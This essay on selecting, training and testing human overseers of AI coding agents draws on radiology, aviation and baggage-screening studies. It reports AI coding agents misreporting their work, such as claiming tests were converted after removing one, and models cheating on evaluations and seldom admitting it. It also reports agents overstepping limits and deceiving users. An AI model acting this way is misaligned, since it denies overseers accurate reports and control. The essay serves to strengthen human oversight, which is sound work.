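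Pooling overseers' experience would help with the shortage of examples. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over many tasks. If 100 overseers each find two or three silent defects in three months, together they have more than 200, which could be enough to learn where a new model tends to go wrong.

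### Reading a trace is unlike viewing a scan

A radiologist can take in a whole X-ray at a glance, but an overseer has to read a log of 200 actions a few lines at a time. She may need to remember action 12 to see why action 150 is wrong.

Experts' ability to learn a lot from a first glance therefore probably does not carry over to traces. Learning what to skip is more likely to, since experienced programmers also read less of the code. A CT scan is more like a trace than an X-ray is, because radiologists have to scroll through it. Radiologists who covered more of the lung in CT scans found more nodules.

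A display can bring back part of the overview, for example by listing every changed file on one screen. That would help an overseer notice that the billing agent had edited the login page, but it wouldn't show her that the refund line was wrong.

Unlike a tumour, an agent also describes its own work, sometimes misleadingly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its closing message it said, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. An overseer could have found the contradiction only by reading the agent's reasoning, which few of the interviewed developers did.

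Misleading descriptions can fool people who know agents well. When an automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice skimmed the flagged runs and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference mattered.

Asking the agent does not reliably solve this problem. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models AISI tested for cheating in cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that when asked about it afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

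If agents send confident closing messages with bad work as well as good, those messages are a poor cue, and reading more of them won't make an overseer better at detecting faults. The log is usually a better place to look. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation group METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent in the collection managed to erase the evidence from its transcript or other logs.

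Experienced overseers will probably look selectively, because they have too much to read and know a few patterns to look for. Whether this helps them catch more faults depends on the kind of fault. Visible failures and familiar tricks, such as edited tests, come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Silent defects in ordinary-looking code from a new model are furthest from meeting them, and overseers have to rely mainly on their knowledge of the subject to catch these defects.

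### When an AI monitor chooses what people see

Increasingly, another AI system reads an agent's trace before a person does. AISI used a language model to read each agent's full trace and mark the actions that broke the rules. It checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still have missed some cases, AISI treats its results as minimum rates.

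A monitor like this takes over much of the search, leaving the overseer to judge what it flags. Suppose a set of jobs contains 100 faults, the monitor flags 80, and the overseer recognises 90% of those. Together they catch 72. An overseer who recognised every flagged fault would raise the total to 80, but to catch more she would also have to check work the monitor didn't flag. When staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed cases that an AI tool had flagged as cheating, they could remove the false alarms, but they acknowledged that the tool might have missed other cases.

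Gabor and colleagues found that AI judges were highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. If AI monitors handle those cases, people will mostly see the doubtful ones, where subject expertise matters more. For example, a reviewer needs to understand billing to decide whether a cancelled charge with a partial refund should lower the balance. Knowing how agents usually fail won't answer that question, though it is still useful to whoever designs the monitor.

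A monitor can also direct the overseer's eyes during a run. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a system to decide which readings to highlight for someone supervising four delivery drones, each with eight readings. At every step, the system tries to keep this penalty low:

penalty = sum of (importance × gap between the true reading and what the person believes) + 500 × number of highlights

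A rotor reads 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and its importance is 100. The penalty is 100 for each step the overseer doesn't know that a rotor has failed, and 500 for each step a highlight is on the screen. Ignoring everything else, a one-step highlight is worthwhile only if the overseer learns of the failure more than five steps sooner because of it. The designers chose these numbers, so their knowledge of drones partly determines where the overseer looks.

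So far, Klößner and colleagues have tested the system only with simulated gaze, and it sometimes failed to highlight critical events. The simulation also assumes that anyone who looks at a reading then knows its true value. Real people can look at a reading and still be wrong, as the airline pilots were when they accepted false mode labels.

Someone also has to check the monitors. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a healthcare platform. Other agents reviewed the code, and automatic checks monitored the system. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 20 of 100 checks had stopped and the other 80 had passed, it would have shown 100%. The reviewing agents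 used the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

She responded by recreating known failures to see whether the tests caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. This skill at checking was useful even though she could not have written the software herself. But she could judge only what she could see. She could try out a new page in a private copy of the system, but she couldn't tell directly whether a backup was usable, and several of the backup monitors checked only that intermediate steps had happened. A better check would be to restore last night's backup and see whether yesterday's appointments are in it.

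## Choosing and training overseers

A company that needs someone to oversee its billing agent could hire the billing specialist, the product manager who knows the agent, or the medical device tester. Each has one of the three kinds of expertise and would have to learn the other two.

Familiarity with the agent is the weakest reason to hire someone, because people can pick it up by using the agent, and much of it goes out of date when the model changes. Subject expertise and checking skill both stay useful after a change of model, but subject expertise takes years to acquire, while a company may be able to teach checking. This favours hiring for subject expertise and training people in the rest, if knowing the subject makes someone a better overseer.

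### Subject expertise and success with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating is closer to subject expertise than to programming ability. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she told the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to enforce.

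| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

These figures compare sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be nearly as useful as mastery.

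Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert prompt. An expert would therefore have to read about five times as much per prompt to review all the output.

Occupation mattered less than expertise. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that changed code, managers did slightly better than software engineers. This evidence gives companies little reason to consider only programmers to oversee agents.

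But the comparison between novices and experts is partly circular. A session counts as a verified success if Claude judges that the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains firm evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change or the user's confirmation. The expertise rating depends partly on what users ask the agent to verify and on whether they correct the agent or the agent corrects them.

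Suppose two people receive identical code from an AI agent. One accepts it, while the other asks the agent to run the tests, which pass. The second person looks more expert, and only her session contains the evidence needed to count as a verified success. Experts would therefore seem more successful even if everyone's code were equally good.

Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user who says exactly what she wants makes success easier to recognise. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because novices also had fewer partial successes, which require no firm evidence. Anthropic suggests that managers, similarly, may just be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. A better study would test people's knowledge of the subject before they started and have someone else inspect the results.

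Success at a task is also different from finding faults. The billing job with the missing refunds could easily count as a verified success, since the agent finished and the tests passed. Two studies give better evidence about fault-finding. Stronger programmers fixed more defects in the experiment with silent defects, but experience made no detectable difference in the larger study of assertions.

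### Subject experts who redo the work

Knowing a subject does not by itself teach people where to look. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in psychology or computer science. Each person had 20 minutes to check the points an AI system had given to 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

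Although the researchers had asked them to oversee the system, most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They later called this inefficient because it added a comparison to all of their old work. One participant said the layout of the answers had triggered old grading habits.

After discussing the exercise, all four groups wanted to check only some of the answers. They had several ideas about which ones to choose.

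| Answers to check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Those with no points or full points, and unusual answers | The AI seemed likely to do worst on these |
| Those where too few points would make a student fail | A mistake would do the most harm |
| Those where the AI reports low confidence | It may need the most help there |
| Those that are easy or fun to check | The work would be quicker and more pleasant |

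Choosing answers because they are enjoyable to check is not selective looking as defined here, because enjoyment has little to do with whether a grade is wrong. Feelings can also distort a sensible choice of what to check. One participant concentrated on answers with full points but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another, who looked for students the AI had failed unfairly, enjoyed checking more. Overseers who avoid unpleasant corrections may leave some grades too high.

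Faas and colleagues did not score how many grading errors people found, so we can't tell from the workshops whether regrading or selective looking worked better. The participants had also never used AI for grading. Regrading the first twenty answers may be a good way to learn where an unfamiliar system goes wrong, as long as the overseer then uses what she learned.

Still, these people knew the subject and had done the job before, and most of them started by checking everything. Subject experts may need training in oversight, or a display that discourages them from redoing the work. Two groups designed a screen without a button for accepting or rejecting each grade, so that nobody would feel obliged to decide on every answer. But the software would then no longer record which grades the overseer had approved and which she had skipped.

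### Testing candidates on work with known faults

A work sample is a test in which candidates do a small piece of the real job. For the billing job, candidates could review an agent's finished work after the employer has planted faults in it.

*Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging* (Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier, 2017) introduces a test of how well people find cancerous nodules in chest X-rays. Each of its 78 scored questions shows two X-rays, and exactly one of the four lungs contains a nodule. The person clicks on a lung, and the program circles the nodule. Random guessing would average 25% correct. Untrained people averaged 53%, and five medical professionals averaged 81.5%.

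The test clearly separates trained from untrained people, but an employer can already do that by reading their CVs. The researchers designed it to help find out whether a beginner's score predicts how good they will become, which is a harder question. Every question on the test contains a nodule, so it can't identify people who see nodules in healthy lungs. A work sample for overseers should therefore include some jobs without faults.

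A test for overseers should also include more than two or three faults. Reliability, which measures how consistently a test ranks people, runs from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (perfect consistency). The X-ray test reached 0.80, but by the standard formula for shortened tests, a ten-question version would reach only about 0.34. Reviewing a program reveals more about someone than a click on an X-ray does, so a test for overseers might need fewer questions, but each would take much longer than the roughly 15 seconds an X-ray question takes.

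### The German tests of monitoring

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has run aptitude tests for prospective air traffic controllers since the 1980s, according to its *Air Traffic Control (ATC)*. DLR's psychologists expected pilots and controllers to spend more of their time watching automation, so they began studying whether eye movements could identify people who would do this well.

In *How to Measure Monitoring Performance of Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers*, Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder (2012) tested 90 young applicants for pilot and controller jobs. The applicants watched a simple simulation in which automation moved aircraft between two airports to keep a set number at each. After five minutes, they took control of the traffic. The researchers had decided in advance which parts of the screen a good observer should look at, and when.

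| Where applicants looked while the automation was in control | Correlation with later performance |
|---|---|
| Share of fixations on relevant areas, over the whole period | 0.21 |
| Share of fixations on relevant areas during important operations | 0.30 |
| Time spent on relevant areas before the traffic started moving | 0.33 |

Applicants who looked more at the relevant areas later controlled traffic better. But each gaze measure accounts for only about 5 to 11% of the variation in performance, which is too little to justify rejecting someone because of their gaze.

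The difficulty of the test matters too. In *Identifying Operators Monitoring Appropriately*, Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues describe four versions of the simulation. The easiest was too easy to be informative, and the hardest was too difficult. An employer who tests overseers only on obvious faults, or only on faults that are nearly impossible to spot, would also learn little from the results.

These experiments measured how well people learned the automation's rules, because the automation never failed. In *What the eyes reveal*, Bruder and Hasse (2020) recorded 101 people watching automation that failed at irregular intervals. Eye movements predicted about 75.6% of detections. People who caught a failure had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, especially just before and during the failure.

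How impressive that accuracy is depends on how many failures people caught. If they caught three quarters of them, always predicting that they would catch the failure would be right about as often. People may also look hard at a failing display because they have already noticed the failure. An employer needs to know whether a candidate's gaze today predicts how well they will catch faults next year, and finding out requires tracking the performance of the people it hires.

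Low scores may also reflect a lack of practice. In Bruder and Hasse's *Differences between experts and novices in the monitoring of automated systems* (2019), 21 experienced pilots and controllers distributed their attention more efficiently than 33 applicants. If experience caused the difference, some applicants would have caught up after training.

### Tests of general abilities

Employers could instead test abilities that don't depend on experience with the job. Burgoyne (2025) studied attention control, the ability to concentrate and resist distraction, in US military trainees. Attention control accounted for 9.1% of the variation in student air traffic controllers' academic results, beyond what the military's standard entrance test explained. For student naval aviators, adding the new tests made only a small difference, which could be due to chance. Doing well academically is also very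 different from catching faults on the job.

The ability to tell unfamiliar objects apart predicts how well beginners learn to read medical images, but perhaps only when they get feedback. In *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images*, Smithson, Eichbaum and Gauthier (2023) measured this ability with invented shapes, then showed 244 untrained people three blood cells at a time and asked which was cancerous. Half the participants were told whether they were right after each of the 60 answers, and the other half only after each of the first ten.

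The correlation between general ability and accuracy was 0.26 with full feedback. With limited feedback it was 0.11, which could easily be due to chance, and in an earlier experiment it was 0.03. Smithson and colleagues suggest that people who get no feedback stick to simple rules they formed on the first, easy examples. If so, a company that hires talented people but never tells them what they missed may get little benefit from their talent.

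These tests measure how well people tell shapes apart, so they are probably most relevant to people who oversee AI systems that read medical images. That skill has little to do with understanding errors in a program, such as why it ignores refunds.

### Software that recognises an expert's gaze

Software can sometimes tell experts from novices by their eye movements alone. Lounis and colleagues tried several methods of sorting their 32 participants into pilots and novices, using only how often each person's eyes moved from one part of the cockpit to another. The most accurate method was right 91.7% of the time, but reporting the best of several results tends to exaggerate how well a method would work on new people. Airlines also don't need this test to identify pilots, because they can check licences.

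*AutoSIGHT* (Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka, 2025) tested whether software could identify experts from their gaze during a visual inspection task. Six experts and 53 non-experts looked at images of irises and decided whether each was normal or showed something abnormal, such as disease, a patterned contact lens or a printed fake. With 30 seconds of gaze data, the software scored an expert above a non-expert about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 5 seconds of data, it did so about 75% of the time.

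Those averages come from test runs whose results varied widely, probably because each run tested the software on just one expert and one non-expert. The software also took no account of whether people's answers were right. Experts classified between 39 and 52 of the 54 images correctly, and non-experts between 32 and 45, so some non-experts did better than some experts. An employer who selected people by their eye movements could therefore reject the better candidate.

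Dowling and colleagues suggest that companies could require the software to detect a certain amount of expert review before they accept new code. This would be a poor safeguard against silent defects, because the software would presumably have approved the experienced airline pilots who looked at false mode labels and accepted them. A work sample is a more direct test because it measures whether the person found the fault.

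### Showing beginners where experts look

Recordings of experts' gaze can also help train novices. Lounis and colleagues describe an experiment by Kang and Landry in which novices watched a radar screen for aircraft on conflicting courses. Those who could see experts' eye movements on the screen detected conflicts better than those who received only instructions.

In the *GazePrinter* experiment, showing novice programmers where experts had looked changed how they read code but didn't improve their results. Novices who saw the experts' gaze opened an average of 1.9 files each, compared with 3.3 for the others. They also read the files in an order closer to the experts' order, by about 0.77 of a standard deviation.

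But they scored no higher on questions about the program (0.20 points against 0.24 on the first task, and 0.16 against 0.18 on the second), and they were not clearly faster. Both groups scored so low that the tasks may have been too hard for any aid to make a visible difference.

This kind of training may also work better for radar than for code. Once a novice knows which two aircraft to compare, the rest of the task may be fairly easy, but a novice who opens the right file still has to understand it.

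Expert gaze is also of little use during real supervision, because an expert would have to review the job first, and the company could then ask the expert what was wrong.

Trainers can highlight relevant information without having an expert look first. Barzantny (2024), in *Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, trained 139 people with no experience as controllers to watch automatically controlled airspaces for failures. Some practised with the relevant information highlighted, some learned a strategy for directing their attention, and some received neither. Those with highlighting improved the most with practice. They looked at relevant information more often and anticipated failures more easily, even when they also had to control something by hand.

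Across Barzantny's studies, people detected 83% of failures on average. When 19 of them repeated the test about four months later, their performance had hardly changed. This suggests that the skill lasts, although the group was small.

Highlighting requires a designer who knows what to highlight. Researchers running a simulation know which information matters. In the billing job, a designer could highlight every change to the balance calculation because mistakes there are costly, but nobody knows in advance which line is wrong.

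### Practice with immediate feedback

Beginners can learn to spot some faults from feedback alone. When Sunday and colleagues tried out their X-ray test without feedback, people did no better than chance. With feedback on every question, people averaged about twice the chance rate, despite almost no instruction on what nodules look like. These results come from separate trials, so they are only a rough measure of what feedback adds.

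The blood-cell experiment is a fairer comparison because it assigned nearly every participant to a group at random. After the first ten questions, accuracy was 66.5% with continued feedback and 61.5% without it, and the evidence for a real difference was inconclusive.

People also differ in how much they gain from practice. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* reports that untrained participants divided into learners and non-learners. It also mentions an experiment in which pigeons learned to recognise tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer, but could not learn to tell suspicious masses from harmless ones. Practice can evidently teach a viewer with no medical knowledge some visual patterns but not others.

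For overseers of coding agents, this kind of practice probably works best for recurring faults such as edited tests. A company could build exercises from old jobs whose faults were found later, and show the overseer the answer as soon as she gives a verdict. Some exercises should contain no fault, or people will learn to object to everything.

To catch a new kind of fault, an overseer has to work out what could be wrong and find a way to test it.

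### Teaching people to design revealing checks

In the experiment with silent defects, most people who missed a fault had never run a check relevant to it. Training people to design better checks could therefore prevent more misses than training them to interpret results.

A lesson could use the timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overseer could learn to work through four steps:

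1. Choose one requirement from the instructions, such as "merge overlapping classes".
2. Think of a plausible way to misunderstand it. For example, the agent might treat classes as overlapping when one begins just as the other ends.
3. Find an example where the correct reading and the mistaken one give different results. A class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 would do.
4. Write down the correct result before running the program. Here it is two separate classes, so a single class from 9 to 11 would reveal the fault.

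Writing down the answer before seeing the agent's result makes it harder to accept a wrong result just because it looks reasonable. The overseer still needs some subject expertise to think of realistic misunderstandings and know the correct result.

The case for such lessons is based on where people failed, so a company should test whether the lessons work before relying on them. It could give the lesson to a random half of its overseers, have the others spend the same time practising without it, and then test everyone on new kinds of fault. The comparison group is essential because participants in the experiment improved a great deal between the two rounds without any lesson. A company that tested people only before and after a course could easily credit the course with improvement that would have happened anyway.

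### What European law asks of overseers

As Faas and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Grading students and screening job applicants count as high-risk uses, but using a coding agent to edit a billing program usually would not.

Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Developers must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act does not specify qualifications, training hours or a minimum share of faults that an overseer must catch.

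Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Employers therefore need to check the current date for their use. A more general duty, to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, took effect in February 2025.

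Overseers need more than competence and authority. Faas and colleagues cite a theory by Sterz and colleagues that effective overseers must also be in control of their own conduct, which tiredness can prevent, and intend to do the job properly. Some graders in the workshops felt bored, tired or useless after a session of no more than two hours. A company could hire a highly competent person and still get poor oversight if she had to do that work all day.

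## Evaluating overseers

Good hiring and training don't guarantee that an overseer catches faults, so a company has to measure whether she does. Her ordinary work is poor evidence of this, because a silent defect she missed usually looks like correct work to everyone else too. The most direct method is to give her some jobs with known faults and some sound ones, then count how many faults she finds and how many sound jobs she objects to.

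Both counts matter, because an overseer who rejected every job would catch every fault but be useless. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. The most demanding version of their standard also counts harm from the overseer's own mistaken interventions.

### Why easier measures fall short

Companies can collect other measures without planting faults. These are poor scores on their own, but they can help explain a result once the company knows where the faults were.

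| Measure | Why it is a poor score | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | People can run many checks that would never reveal the fault | Which checks the overseer tried before she missed it |
| Confidence | People who miss a fault are often sure of their work | Whether she knows when to ask for a second opinion |
| Approval rate | The right rate depends on how much of the work is sound | Whether she tends to accept work or object to it |
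| Gaze | People can look at a fault without recognising it | Whether she looked at the fault at all |

In the experiment with silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people typed and moved the cursor at similar rates whether they fixed the defect or missed it. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish the two outcomes either.

Counting interventions has a similar weakness. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that someone may intervene because she understands the agent's code, or may just ask for another attempt because the output looks wrong.

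### Separating skill from caution

Suppose Ana finds 80% of faults and objects to 10% of sound jobs, while Ben finds 90% of faults and objects to 30% of sound jobs. Ben may be better at recognising faults, or he may just object more readily. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two possibilities.

The theory assumes that every job gives the overseer some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty jobs usually give more than sound ones, but the amounts overlap because some faults look normal and some sound work looks odd. An overseer objects when the evidence passes a personal threshold. An overseer who lowers that threshold finds more faults but also raises more false alarms.

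Skill is the distance between the average evidence from faulty jobs and the average from sound jobs, measured in standard deviations. Researchers call this distance d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of faults found) − z(share of sound jobs objected to)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

| | Faults found | z | False alarms | z | d′ |
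|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0.842 | 10% | −1.282 | 2.12 |
| Ben | 90% | 1.282 | 30% | −0.524 | 1.81 |

Ana is better at telling faulty work from sound work by this measure, but the company might still prefer Ben. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are faulty, Ana finds 16 faults and raises 98 false alarms, while Ben finds 18 and raises 294. Suppose each false alarm wastes 15 minutes of work at $72 an hour, or $18. Ben's 196 extra false alarms then cost about $3,500, but he also finds two more faults, so choosing him saves money if a missed fault costs more than about $1,760.

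The company could also ask Ana to object more readily. If her d′ stayed at 2.12 while her false alarm rate rose to 30%, she would find about 95% of faults, more than Ben does.

That prediction may be too optimistic. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 airport screeners to inspect some bags as they normally would, and to let others through only if they recognised every object as harmless. Under the stricter rule, 21 screeners became more willing to object. They found 90% of familiar types of prohibited item instead of 79%, and their false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Their average d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although they were the same people and took longer over each bag.

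A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others, so the evidence varies more among dangerous bags than among harmless ones. The formula for d′ assumes that it varies equally. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for the difference:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(share of faults found) − s × z(share of false alarms)]

Here *s* is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by the spread among dangerous ones. When *s* is 1, the formula gives d′. In a second experiment, with 122 screeners, *s* averaged 0.54, and the researchers suggest using 0.5.

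With *s* at 0.5, Ben scores slightly higher than Ana (1.95 versus 1.88). The two may be equally skilled and differ mainly in caution. Silent defects also vary greatly in difficulty, so *s* is probably below 1 for overseers too, but its value for them is uncertain.

A company can avoid guessing *s* by asking overseers to rate how likely each job is to be faulty, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The company can then compare how many faults Ana and Ben would each find if both raised false alarms on, say, 20% of sound jobs.

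### How many faults a test needs

Small tests give very uncertain scores. If an overseer finds 16 of 20 seeded faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If they object to 2 of 20 sound jobs, the interval for their true false alarm rate runs from about 3% to 30%. Finding 80 of 100 faults would narrow the interval for the detection rate to about 71% to 87%.

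Comparing two people is harder still. If Ana and Ben each reviewed 20 faulty and 20 sound jobs, the interval for the difference in their d′ would run from about −1.0 to 1.7. Each would need to review about 370 faulty and 370 sound jobs to distinguish a difference of 0.31 from chance. A test of reasonable length can identify very weak overseers or compare large groups, but it can't rank colleagues of similar ability.

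These intervals are also valid only if the seeded faults resemble the ones the agent actually makes. If they don't, adding more faults of the same kinds won't correct the test.

### Building the test

The test below has 60 jobs, 24 of them faulty. The mix is only an illustration.

| Jobs | Example | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with visible failures | A test fails, but the agent reports success | Whether the overseer is paying attention at all |
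| 10 with silent defects in likely places | The balance ignores refunds | Whether she finds the faults she is looking for |
| 10 with silent defects elsewhere | A change to the login page lets old passwords keep working | Whether her selective looking leaves gaps |
| 12 that are sound but look odd | The agent deletes and rebuilds a test database | Whether she mistakes strange work for wrong work |
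| 24 that are sound and ordinary | The agent renames a variable throughout the program | How often she objects to routine work |

The company should score visible failures separately from silent defects, since most people notice visible failures. An overseer who found all 4 visible failures and 8 of the 20 silent defects would score 50% overall but only 40% on silent defects. The company should also keep her scores for likely and unlikely places separate, because an average could hide that she finds almost nothing outside the places she expects.

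A fault seeded to test an overseer needs a believable log. If a tester changes the code by hand after the agent finishes, the log will not match the code, and the overseer may notice the mismatch instead of the fault. Testers can avoid this by telling the agent to make the mistake while it works. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its own oversight catches the sabotage.

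Someone should investigate every apparent false alarm, because the overseer may have found a real fault that the testers overlooked. The overseer should have to say what is wrong, so that a vague suspicion about a faulty job doesn't count as finding the fault.

The test's time limit should match the time an overseer has at work. With unlimited time, she may find many more faults than she would on a busy afternoon. Afterwards, she could review again, without a time limit, some of the jobs whose faults she missed, mixed with jobs that have no faults. Faults she finds only then suggest that she needs more time, while those she still misses suggest that she needs more knowledge.

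### Making faults as rare as they are at work

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so a test full of faults can overstate how well they perform at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured this among breast radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. Fourteen radiologists read them, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting.

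| | Mixed into normal work | Read in one sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work when they read the cases together in a later session. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But people should, if anything, be more careful when they believe the patients are real.

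How often faults occur may also affect where people look. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

Testing overseers with faults as rare as they are in real work is slow. If one job in 50 is faulty, a test with 20 faults needs 1,000 jobs, which would take 200 working days at five jobs a day. A company could instead measure how well overseers can detect faults by using a test with a higher share of faulty jobs, and occasionally slip a job with a planted fault into normal work to check how well they usually detect them.

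Even a few seeded jobs can change the apparent fault rate a lot. If an overseer reviews 25 jobs a week and meets a real fault about once a fortnight, adding one seeded job a week would raise the share of faulty jobs from 2% to almost 6%. Evans and colleagues raised the share of images with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, but thought the change was too small to affect the results.

The company must also keep seeded faults out of the real billing program. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted cases fictitious names and blocked them from producing official reports. A company could send seeded work to a separate copy of the program, whether or not the overseer approves it.

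### Finding out why someone missed a fault

Two overseers can miss the same number of faults but need different help. Gaze recordings and software logs show how far each overseer got toward detecting the faults they missed, much as eye tracking distinguishes three kinds of missed findings in radiology.

| What the records show | Likely problem | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| She never opened the faulty file | She misjudged where faults occur, or ran out of time | A better guide to risky places, random checks, or fewer jobs |
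| She looked at the faulty lines but ran no relevant check | She did not realise what could be wrong | Practice with similar faults and with designing checks |
| A check gave a wrong result and she accepted it | She did not know the right answer | Teaching the subject, and writing down the expected result first |
| She noticed the fault but approved the job | She thought it minor, or was reluctant to object | Clear rules about what to reject, and the authority to do it |

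Logs are enough to show that an overseer never opened a file, but if she did open it, only an eye tracker can show whether she looked at the faulty lines or scrolled past them.

The airport experiment shows how gaze data can help identify ways to improve performance. Working as they normally did, screeners found 79% of the prohibited items they knew from training but only 58% of unfamiliar ones. They had looked at about the same share of both (71% and 74%), so they probably missed more of the unfamiliar items because they didn't recognize them. Showing them more kinds of weapon should therefore help more than telling them to search harder.

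Screeners found 79% of the familiar items, although the eye tracker recorded them looking at only 71%. They must have found some items without a recorded look, either because they saw them at the edge of their vision or because the tracker was slightly off. Someone may therefore have searched an area even if the tracker recorded no look there.

Questioning the overseer can reveal misunderstandings that gaze data and logs don't show. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible, who must explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, work on it stops until someone can. A person could pass such an audit and still overlook a particular fault, so it would complement, not replace, a test with seeded faults.

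### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have long tested screeners during normal work. Real weapons are so rare that many airports use software to project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. This gives screeners frequent feedback and counters the tendency to miss rare items. At many airports, EU rules require screeners to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they find too few of these images.

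*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the fake weapons projected into X-ray images. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about 34% unrealistic, including 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

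Screeners may learn to recognise fake weapons instead of real ones, so their scores probably overstate how many real weapons they would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who score well also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

An overseer could also recognize seeded faults in code as planted, for example if one tester writes them all in the same style. Using faults that the agent made in past jobs would reduce this risk, as long as the overseer hasn't seen those jobs before.

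The share of fake weapons caught also leaves out false alarms, so a company that plants faults in normal work should record how often overseers object to jobs that were done correctly, too.

### Test sets for people who read mammograms

Everyone who reads breast screening images in the UK must take part in a testing scheme, according to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023). The scheme offers a set of 60 cases twice a year, with many more difficult cancers than readers usually see.

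Test results are only loosely related to performance at work. *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for 536 mammogram readers in England. The correlation between cancers missed in the test and at work was 0.23, so test results accounted for only about 5% of the variation in real misses. The researchers say the test "accurately reflects" real performance, which seems too generous.

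But the records of real misses are unreliable too. *Look how far we have come* reports that screening finds about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women in rich countries. A reader who is the first to examine 1,500 cases a year would therefore see only about 12 to 22 cancers, so luck strongly affects how many she misses. The English records also included a miss only when a second reader found the cancer. The test may therefore measure skill better than the correlation suggests.

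The tests are probably most useful for identifying people who need help. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025), an international study, found that 2.7% of readers detected extremely few cancers and 1.8% had an extremely low rate of correctly clearing healthy women.

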